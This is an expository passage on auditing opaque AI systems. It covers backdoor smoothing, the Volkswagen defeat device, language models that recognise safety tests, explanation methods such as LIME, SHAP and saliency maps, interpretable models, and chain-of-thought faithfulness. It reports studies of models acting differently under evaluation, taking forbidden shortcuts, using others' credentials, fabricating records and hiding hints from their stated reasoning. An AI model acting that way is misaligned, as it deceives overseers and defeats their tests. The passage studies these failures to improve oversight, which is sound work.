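The bank can protect itself to some extent without finding the backdoor. It can add random noise to each application, run the classifier on several noisy versions, and average the results. This smoothing gives similar inputs nearly the same output, so a small alteration has little effect, even if the supplier is dishonest. But the bank has to decide how large an alteration to guard against, because the guarantee does not extend to larger ones and more noise makes the classifier less accurate. The supplier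 could also prove that it had trained the model exactly as agreed, although somebody would have to vouch for the random numbers used in training too. This helps less if the bank relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

An auditor can also learn more from ordinary tests when a system's output changes smoothly with its inputs. Suppose a lender's score changes by at most 0.01 for each £1,000 of income. If an auditor tests every £1,000 from zero to £100,000, any income in that range is within £500 of a tested one, so 101 tests are enough to know every score to within 0.005. But this advantage soon disappears as the number of inputs grows. Testing every combination of ten values for each of 20 facts about an applicant would take 10²⁰ tests.

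### Systems that behave differently under test

These calculations assume that the system in the test behaves like the one in use, which was not true of Volkswagen's diesel cars. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of installing software that detected an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, the cars gave off up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, so the official measurements were accurate only for cars being tested. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

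Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before without reading the software, by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen's emissions were 15 to 35 times the American limit, and another's were 5 to 20 times the limit. The company had been selling such cars in the United States since the 2009 model year, so the criticism came too late to prevent most of the pollution. But it showed that outsiders can expose a rigged test if they can observe the product in normal use.

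The owner of a learned system can go wrong in a similar way without writing any special software. If auditors use a fixed set of questions that the owner knows, the owner can train the model to answer those questions well, and its behaviour on other questions may hardly change. The owner has then in effect built one of Moore's other machines. This need not be fraud, since the owner may honestly believe that the questions represent the whole task.

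The owner may also submit a different model from the one people use. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on which of two answers visitors prefer. It came second. The version Meta had released to the public was ranked later and came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry had been customised to appeal to voters. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but the ranking still gave a misleading picture of the released model.

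Auditors can guard against both problems by keeping their questions secret, using new ones each time, and checking that the model they test is the one in use. This check is hard for anyone who can reach the model only through the owner's website.

### Models that recognise tests

Language models can often distinguish a test from real use, though nobody programmed them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The term need not imply consciousness, because researchers measure it by asking a model to classify conversations, reading the reasoning it writes before answering, or examining its activations.

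In 2025 Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of conversations from tests and from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, which means that, given a random conversation of each type, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the people in the study scored 0.92. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes another 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified what a safety test was meant to measure. The ability extends beyond a few companies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between tests and real use in all six open-weight models it examined, which came from four families. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found the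 ability in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In November 2026, OpenAI published a study comparing how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar real situations in Codex, its programming tool. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of the test cases, depending on the model, the model's working included a statement that it was being tested. The same was true in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real cases, so some of these statements were false alarms.

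All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The Volkswagens, by contrast, behaved better when they recognised a test. The models may have done worse because they mistook the test's purpose. Attempts in which the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time, against 22.8 per cent when it inferred that it was supposed to resist malicious instructions. But the wrong guesses may have been more common in harder cases, and the study could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

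People usually fear that a model will behave better when told it is being tested, and an informal experiment found this effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports giving Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of attempts, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a behaviour benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

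A model can recognise a test without behaving differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. Where results differ, the cause may be the models or the tests, and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor.

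Developers' own reports do not always establish how far a test's results can be trusted. Anthropic examined transcripts of its automated safety audits with tools that read a model's internals. In 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even whether it became better or worse. The objection is reasonable, because a reader who knows only that the results are distorted cannot correct for the distortion.

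Measured failure rates may also be too low. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. If a model behaves differently under test, 3,000 clean trials limit only the rate at which it fails in tests, not in use.

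### Watching systems in use

The natural remedy is to sample real use, as the researchers did with the Volkswagens. If staff check 30,000 randomly chosen outputs a day and find no failures in 100 days, they have three million clean trials. With ten million uses a day, the highest failure rate consistent with that result would produce about 10 failures a day instead of 10,000. But staff must be able to recognise a failure, and the system must stay the same throughout. If the model changed after 50 days, they would have to start the count again.

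Continued monitoring can also reveal faults that no tester thought of. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring and auditing programs that search for failures. Infobae reports that those searches found models using other people's credentials to finish tasks and fabricating records without telling the user. OpenAI has also made new tests from failures it observed in a long-running model, and found that improving the results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use. This is some evidence that incomplete tests can still be good, although it comes from the company that built both the model and the tests.

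Monitoring finds a fault only after it has begun, so it prevents harm only when there is time to notice and act. It is also easier for a system's owner than for outside critics. Anyone can hire a car and measure its exhaust, but an independent auditor cannot normally read other people's conversations with a chatbot or find out which applicants a lender refused.

Most engineering, including aviation, relies on incomplete tests. Aviation regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Testing alone could not establish this, because it would take three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Manufacturers also rely on analysis of the design, reports from aircraft in service, and backup systems. Backups greatly reduce the risk when failures are independent. If each of two sensors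 fails once in 10,000 flights, both fail together about once in 100 million. But two copies of the same model given the same input will tend to fail together. Even a different model may not be an adequate backup, since new attackers usually beat the Go program built on another type of network too.

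## Explanations computed for opaque models

An auditor who changes the surname on a loan application already suspects that surnames matter, but a refused applicant may have no idea what counted against her. Researchers have developed methods meant to tell her, which are separate from the model and produce post-hoc explanations of its outputs. (A language model can also explain its own answer, which raises different problems.) An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output. A faithful explanation would let critics challenge the grounds of a decision, but an unfaithful one could lead them to criticise the wrong fault or persuade them that there is none.

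### A simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It relies on the hope that a complicated model behaves simply near a single case, much as a short stretch of a curve looks straight. If a network has labelled a photograph "wolf", LIME explains the label in five steps:

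1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make many copies, and grey out a random selection of patches in each.
3. Run the copies through the network and record the probability it gives to "wolf".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum to the results, with one number per patch, and allow only a few patches a number other than zero.

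The fitted sum is the one that minimises the total of

weight × (network's output − simple model's output)²

over all the copies. The patches with the largest positive numbers are the explanation. For a text, the method removes words instead of greying out patches. None of this requires more than black-box access.

Ribeiro and his co-authors tested LIME's faithfulness on models simple enough to read, which relied on at most ten words for any one product review. LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words. This is encouraging, but models that people can already read least need explaining. In the same paper, they acknowledge two limits. If a network labels photographs "retro" because of their brownish tint, no patch of the image is responsible. And if the model's output curves sharply near the case being explained, no weighted sum will fit it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019)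 points out that the random copies also add some uncertainty.

### Credit shared among the inputs

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases its method, SHAP, on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output and a baseline, usually the model's average output.

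Imagine learning an applicant's details one at a time. Each new detail changes the score we expect her to get, and SHAP credits the detail with that change. The credit depends on the order in which we learn the details, so SHAP averages over every possible order. With M inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and f(S) is the expected score when we know only those inputs. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

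Lundberg and Lee showed that only this division of credit has three properties they wanted. The credits and the baseline add up to the output, an absent input gets no credit, and if a model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's credit never falls. These rules are sensible, but they don't show how the output would change if somebody changed an input.

The exact sum is rarely practical, since 20 inputs already give more than a million sets, so the software approximates it. A common shortcut treats the inputs as independent, so the model can end up scoring people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Lundberg and Lee also report that SHAP's explanations matched human intuition better than those of several older methods. That match is of little help to a critic, who is looking for models that do what people would not expect.

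### The smallest change that alters the outcome

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for an applicant to get another decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a lender who refuses someone earning £30,000 and tells her that she would have got the loan if she earned £45,000. They proposed counterfactual explanations during a dispute over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, and they wanted explanations that people could act on without understanding the model.

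To find such a change, a program keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's details, x′, to minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the score f(x′) is far from the desired score y′. The second measures how far the invented details are from the real ones, x. The program raises λ until the score is close enough. To compare pounds of income with years of age, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that detail typically varies among the people in the data (its median absolute deviation).

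Suppose the applicant could get the loan by earning £15,000 more or by owing £4,000 less. If income typically varies by £10,000 and debts by £2,000, dividing each change by the typical variation gives distances of 1.5 and 2, so she hears about her income, which has the shorter distance. If debts typically varied by £4,000, the second distance would be 1 and she would hear about her debts instead, even though she and the model were the same.

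The method can expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores, using data known to produce bias against Black students. They then looked for changes to each student's data that would produce an average predicted score. Their first attempt gave nonsensical results, including fractional values for race. When they restricted race to the two values in the data, the program changed Black students' race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

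The same paper warns against the reverse inference, that a model ignores a trait because the explanation doesn't mention it. An applicant might have got the loan with either a higher income or a different surname. If the program reports only the income, the explanation is true but hides the discrimination. Reporting several different counterfactuals would make this less likely, but somebody has to decide how many to look for and which to show the applicant.

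The method also works badly on photographs, because the smallest change that alters a network's label is often barely visible and so explains nothing to people.

### Two models with the same attribution

A method that reduces a model to one number per input loses information about the model. Suppose one lender approves only applicants who have both a steady job and a clean repayment record, while another approves anyone who has at least one of the two.

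| The applicant has | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Refuses (0) | Refuses (0) |
| A job only | Refuses (0) | Approves (1) |
| A clean record only | Refuses (0) | Approves (1) |
| Both | Approves (1) | Approves (1) |

Suppose an applicant meets both conditions and the baseline is someone who meets neither. At the first lender, which requires both, the condition we learn first adds 0 and the other adds 1. At the second, which requires only one, the first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each condition a Shapley value of 1/2 at both lenders. But if the applicant loses her job, the first lender will refuse her and the second will not. She cannot tell from the Shapley values which lender she is dealing with, though she could find out by resubmitting her application once with no job listed.

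The tie depends on the baseline. If we instead compare her with a population in which half the people have a job and, independently, half have a clean record, each condition gets 3/8 at the first lender and 1/8 at the second. These numbers distinguish the two lenders, but they also depend on who else is in the population.

LIME's result depends on how it weights the four rows. If it weights them equally, it also gives 1/2 and 1/2 for both lenders. If it ignores the applicant who has neither condition, it gives each condition 1 at the first lender and 0 at the second, which correctly predicts the effect of losing one of them. The user chooses the weighting, and may not know how much it affects the result. Wachter and colleagues found that simple local models can give widely varying estimates of importance even with only one input.

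Part of the difficulty is that the conditions work together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that credit for single features cannot represent even some very simple functions of correlated features, and so proposes giving credit to groups of features. In the loan example, a group score could show that the first lender rewards the two conditions only when they occur together.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

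Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that the trouble extends well beyond toy lenders. The theorem is about someone who sees only an attribution and wants to know how the model behaves near a particular case, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the score. It has these conditions:

- The method is complete, which means that the credits add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline.
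- It is also linear: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, the credit for a feature depends only on that feature's function.
- The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes some values outside the range in question.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

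SHAP is complete and linear, and so is integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the case. For any rule that uses only such an attribution to choose between two possible behaviours, the theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it is absent. Both are calculated for the least favourable model. A coin toss has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, so it reaches the limit.

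The reason is easiest to see in a model with one input. If a score depends on income alone, income gets all the credit, which equals the applicant's score minus the average score. An applicant who scores 0.6 when the average is 0.5 gets a credit of 0.1, whether the score is rising or falling at her income. An applicant with exactly the average score gets a credit of zero, even if a small change in her income would change the score sharply. Bilodeau and his co-authors describe clinical trial researchers who misread such credits, taking Shapley values near zero to show that some rules for admitting patients had no effect on survival results.

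The theorem concerns the least favourable model, so attributions might still work well on the networks people train in practice. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of their datasets. They used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all, then changed the feature to check. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing on both tasks. Simpler local methods, including LIME and the plain gradient, could do better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

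SHAP values correctly measure each input's share of the difference between the model's output and a baseline, but it is a mistake to read them as predictions of how the output would change if an input changed. For anyone who wants such a prediction and can query the model, the paper recommends changing the input many times and observing the output, which amounts to auditing a single case.

### Heat maps that ignore the model

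Explanations of image classifiers are often heat maps, also called saliency maps, which colour the pixels that supposedly mattered. Many methods for drawing these maps compute gradients, so they need white-box access. People usually judge a map by whether it highlights something sensible, such as the bird in a picture that the network has labelled "bird".

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised a better test. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the map after each step. This erases what the network learned, so a map that explains what it learned ought to change completely. Maps of the plain gradient and maps from a method called GradCAM did change. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not, however many layers the researchers randomised.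 These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in a picture without using the network.

Integrated gradients fell in between. The bird was still recognisable in its maps after several layers had gone, but the signs of the numbers, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the original. Someone judging by eye could easily have missed this.

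In a second test, Adebayo and his co-authors shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels. These networks had learned no general connection between a digit's shape and its label, but Guided Backpropagation still gave plausible maps that marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the randomisation test's result depends on the pictures. In its modified version of the test, each picture contained more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the right object and looked different for a random network. So the first result does not show that the method fails for every task, though a user looking at the map for an ordinary photograph still cannot tell whether it depends on the network.

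Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a map could respond to every weight and still highlight the wrong regions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised the network, and infers that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. Even a map of the right region may have limited use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) shows two essentially identical maps of one photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence that it shows a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it shows a flute.

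### Explanations that disagree

Usually nobody knows the correct explanation, so users often compare several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the explanations disagreed. One recalled a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal in one method's explanation and favoured approval in another's.

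Krishna and his co-authors then measured how much six methods disagreed. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the 11 words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of those words held the same position in both lists. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed well when both worked with the same patches (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation between two gradient methods that worked with single pixels was 0.001.

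Disagreement does not prove that either method is unfaithful. LIME with narrow weights and SHAP can give different numbers for the lender who wants both conditions, and each can be correct for the question it addresses. The danger is that users may have no sound way to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86 per cent of responses people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose. According to work the researchers cite, people defending a model can also construct misleading explanations.

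### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Even an imperfect explanation might help if it led people to notice a bad model. Ribeiro and his co-authors deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. In its 20 training pictures, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, first without explanations and then with them.

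| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible basis | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is the standard example of explanations working, but the experiment had no comparison group, and the students may have learned something just from looking at the pictures twice. It also didn't include a good model, so explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall in trust.

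A second experiment in the same paper avoided that problem by asking people to choose between two models. Both classified internet posts as Christian or atheist. The first was 94 per cent accurate on test posts from the same collection but only 57 per cent accurate on other websites, because it relied on accidental clues like the word "Posting" in the message headers. The second, trained without many of those clues, scored 89 per cent on the test posts and 69 per cent on the websites. Anyone who went by the usual test would have chosen the worse model. Members of the public who knew nothing about machine learning were good at picking the better model when they saw explanations.

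In both experiments the fault was obvious once somebody pointed to it, since most people know that snow does not make an animal a wolf. When the fault is less obvious, explanations may just make people more likely to agree with the system. Ribeiro and colleagues cite earlier findings that explanations increase people's acceptance of film recommendations and other automated systems. They count this in favour of explanations, but greater acceptance is an improvement only if it is warranted. They also describe a network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one. The explanation highlighted the fretboard, and they say this increases trust in the network even though its answer was wrong.

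Krishna and his co-authors cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which simple, supposedly interpretable models could leave people less able to detect and correct a model's mistakes. They also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists did not understand the common explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults. The evidence for explanations is therefore strongest when the people using them know the subject and are looking for a fault they would recognise.

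### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should stop trying to explain black boxes when a decision can seriously affect someone's life. They should use an interpretable model, one simple enough in form for a person to follow from input to output. Her main argument is short:

1. If an explanation matched the black box perfectly, it could replace the black box.
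2. So any explanation that cannot replace it must be wrong in some cases.
3. Nobody knows which cases those are, so nobody can fully trust the explanation or the black box.
4. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, and it is usually just as accurate.
5. Therefore high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models.

The first two steps count against explanations that try to imitate the whole model. An imitation that agrees with the black box on 90 per cent of cases gives a false account of the other 10 per cent, and even where the two agree, the imitation may use different features. The argument is weaker against narrower explanations. For example, it can be exactly true of the model that an applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000, even though that statement could not replace the model. Rudin objects to such counterfactuals for other reasons, including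 that they do not help a person weigh facts the model never received.

Complexity also causes clerical mistakes. By Rudin's count, the COMPAS score depends on more than 130 answers. If staff mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73 per cent of questionnaires will contain at least one error. (The score's maker disputes how many of the answers count.)

As an alternative, she offers a list of rules that a program called CORELS found in the Broward County data. It predicts that a defendant will be arrested within two years in any of three situations:

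- The defendant is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
- The defendant has more than three prior offences.

For everybody else it predicts no arrest. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule corrects at least 1 per cent of the predictions. Rudin reports that the resulting list has true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. A defence lawyer can read the list in seconds and ask why being a young man should count against her client. But she cannot learn from the list whether the arrest records used to build it reflect crime or policing.

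### The pneumonia model

The best case for Rudin's view comes from medicine. An earlier project had trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat the low-risk ones as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients and chose a simpler model. They did so because another readable system, trained on the same kind of data, had learned the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

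The pattern was real, but only because doctors knew that asthma was dangerous and gave these patients more intensive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, explains that a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would withdraw the treatment that had made it true.

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a type of model that is more flexible than a list of rules but still readable. On a suitable scale, the predicted risk is a sum:

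risk = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

Training can give each function any shape, and a doctor can look at each one as a graph. A few more terms cover pairs of features. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) reports that the model had 56 components, and *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) reports that its data covered 14,199 patients. The graph for asthma showed a lower risk for patients with the condition.

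In slides from a later talk, Caruana (2022) lists other features besides asthma that the graphs showed lowering the predicted risk, including histories of chest pain and heart disease. He adds that the model is good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under existing care, but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

An auditor could have found the asthma problem in a neural network by altering that one entry in patients' records. But Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, asks what other bad patterns the network might contain that the readable system had missed. An auditor could also alter every entry in turn, but asthma may affect the network's predictions differently in each patient, so the results for some patients need not hold for others. In the additive model, apart from the terms for pairs of entries, a single graph shows the effect of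 asthma for every patient, though it still takes a doctor to see that the effect is absurd.

Rudin herself grants that explanations can sometimes reveal a model's faults. She mentions a network that based its reading of X-rays partly on the word "portable", which was printed on the image and identified the type of machine. She says an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this.

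### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, though she says this holds mainly for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, debts and past arrests. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpretable results helped the team to find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

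Others have built readable models for such tables. *InterpretML* (2019) includes software for an additive model like the pneumonia one, designed to be about as accurate as leading opaque methods. Most of this evidence comes from people who develop interpretable models, and even they disagree with one another. Caruana and colleagues start from the premise that more accurate models are often less intelligible. In the earlier pneumonia project, the simpler model scored about 0.02 lower than the neural networks on the team's measure of accuracy, a small loss in exchange for avoiding the asthma mistake.

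Rudin's claim is weaker for images, as she partly admits. She writes that neural networks have brought major gains in this area and that interpretability is much harder to define, since a single pixel means nothing alone. She thinks designers can still build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy, for example by having a network compare a new picture with earlier cases. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* describes another attempt, a classifier designed to show how much each patch of an image contributes to the result. A person can then see where the evidence came from but not how the network used it, which is the same criticism Rudin makes of heat maps.

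Readable models are even harder to build for language. They can sort posts by topic from a list of words, but a word's meaning depends on the words around it, and nobody has produced rules that a person could read through and that write or answer questions as well as a large language model. Designers can use an opaque model to extract facts from a text or an image and a readable one to make the decision. The Covid-19 tool that radiologists criticised did this. Anyone could follow its decision tree, but the tree could not show whether the neural networks had identified the signs in the X-ray correctly.

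Rudin's proposed rule allows for such cases, since it bars black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions only when an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) later restated this rule more strictly, requiring whoever deploys a black box to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. This would be nearly impossible to prove, because such a model could exist even if a search failed to find it. Rudin's milder proposal, that organisations should have to publish the accuracy of the best interpretable model they tried, is easier to enforce. It would also let outside critics with similar data challenge the published figure by trying to build a more accurate interpretable model.

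### What a critic can claim

The methods support different complaints, and most of the mistakes come from using one method to support another's.

| What the critic has | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A LIME explanation that fits well | These parts of the input mattered to the output near this case | How the model treats other cases |
| SHAP values | This is each input's share of the difference from the baseline | Whether changing an input would change the decision |
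| A heat map that depends on the weights | The network may have used this region | What it did with the region |
| A counterfactual | This change would have altered the decision | Whether other facts, such as race, would have altered it too |
| An interpretable model | This is the rule, and it applies to everyone | Whether the data and the purpose are sound |

An explanation is often most useful for suggesting a test. If a heat map highlights the snow in a photo labelled "wolf", a critic can paste the wolf onto grass and see whether the label changes. If it does, the complaint no longer depends on the map. But the critic has to be able to submit new inputs. Without that ability, a loan applicant who receives one counterfactual in a letter has to trust that the lender calculated it correctly and did not choose the least embarrassing of several.

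## Stated reasons and machine critics

A refused applicant can ask a language model why it gave an answer and get a fluent reply, which a heat map cannot provide. Developers can also use one model to look for faults in another's work, far faster than human reviewers could. Stated reasons might overcome opacity, and machine critics might meet Wiener's demand that understanding keep pace with the machine. Both depend on how far people can trust what the models write.

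### Working or afterthought

Most leading language models now write out reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. This text may be part of the computation, like the figures someone jots down during a long multiplication, or it may be only a plausible explanation for an answer the model would have given anyway.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why the text must sometimes be part of the computation. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes through the layers in one direction only. A model with 100 layers can therefore take at most about 100 steps, each building on the last, before it has to write something. Its own text is the only route from the last layer back to the first. By writing 1,000 tokens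 and reading them as it goes, the model can link up to

100 layers × 1,000 tokens = 100,000 steps

On hard enough tasks, a model has to write out some of its reasoning. On easier tasks it may still tend to do so, but it can also reason in its activations without writing anything down. Korbak and colleagues add that a model could in principle use words with private meanings. They think today's models mostly use words as people do, because they learned from human writing.

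Training pushed older chatbots to look helpful in everything they wrote, including the reasoning they produced when told to "think step by step". Developers of newer reasoning models mostly reward the final answer and leave the chain of thought alone, so training puts less pressure on that text to look good.

Many researchers don't make these distinctions. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought (CoT) also treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among the 42 medical papers, 16 did so.

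### Hints that go unmentioned

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Before asking a multiple-choice question, they either showed the model worked examples in which the right answer was always (A) or said they thought a particular answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 shifted towards the suggested answers, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. One model was asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. When the prompt favoured "implausible", the model argued that the eighteen was probably a yard line in American football or golf.

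*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* grants that this experiment refutes the simplest account, in which a question affects the answer only through the chain of thought. But the experiment tested models that were prompted to show their working, not trained to use it.

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers put six types of hint into exam questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer, or a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. When the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint appeared in its chain of thought in 25 per cent of cases for Claude and 39 per cent for DeepSeek. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

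In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the grader rewarded that answer. The model learned to follow the hint more than 99 per cent of the time. In all but one setting, fewer than 2 per cent of its chains of thought mentioned the hint.

Later models vary widely in how often they acknowledge hints that change their answers. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave the same six types of hint to 12 open-weight models. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of roughly 36,000 runs. In those runs, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted the rate of acknowledgement better than its size did. These rates are approximate, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results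 up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful chains of thought even on ordinary questions, where researchers had not planted hints. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two opposite questions, with a different line of reasoning for each.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a vast computation leaves things out. They replaced each chain that had failed the hint test with three dots. In many settings this changed the answer in more than a fifth of cases, and in one setting in 60 per cent, so the model had been using the text even though it didn't mention the hint.

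They also sampled many chains for the same question. With the professor hint, one model's chance of mentioning it in at least one chain rose to nearly 90 per cent over 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in metadata or a visual pattern.

The result for the professor hint is less reassuring for someone who reads only one chain. If only one chain in ten mentions the hint, there is a 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 per cent, chance that at least one of 16 will. An auditor who can repeat the question would probably find the hint, but someone who reads a single chain would miss it nine times out of ten. That reader would be misled about why the model gave its answer, whether we call the chain incomplete or unfaithful.

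METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) gives a stronger reply. It treats the chain as a scratchpad and examines what happens when a model needs the scratchpad to use the clue. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", for example, a model might write that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. The dream is made up, but the chain contains every step of the calculation, and a reader can see that none of those steps comes from the original problem.

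METR examined 21,272 runs in which the clue was too complicated to use without written working. The model plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue in only three of them. A second model, reading this working without seeing the clues, detected 99.3 per cent of the cases where the first had used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of the others. This error rate would still produce many false alarms if models rarely used clues. If one answer in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would flag about 39 of the 1,000, 38 of them wrongly.

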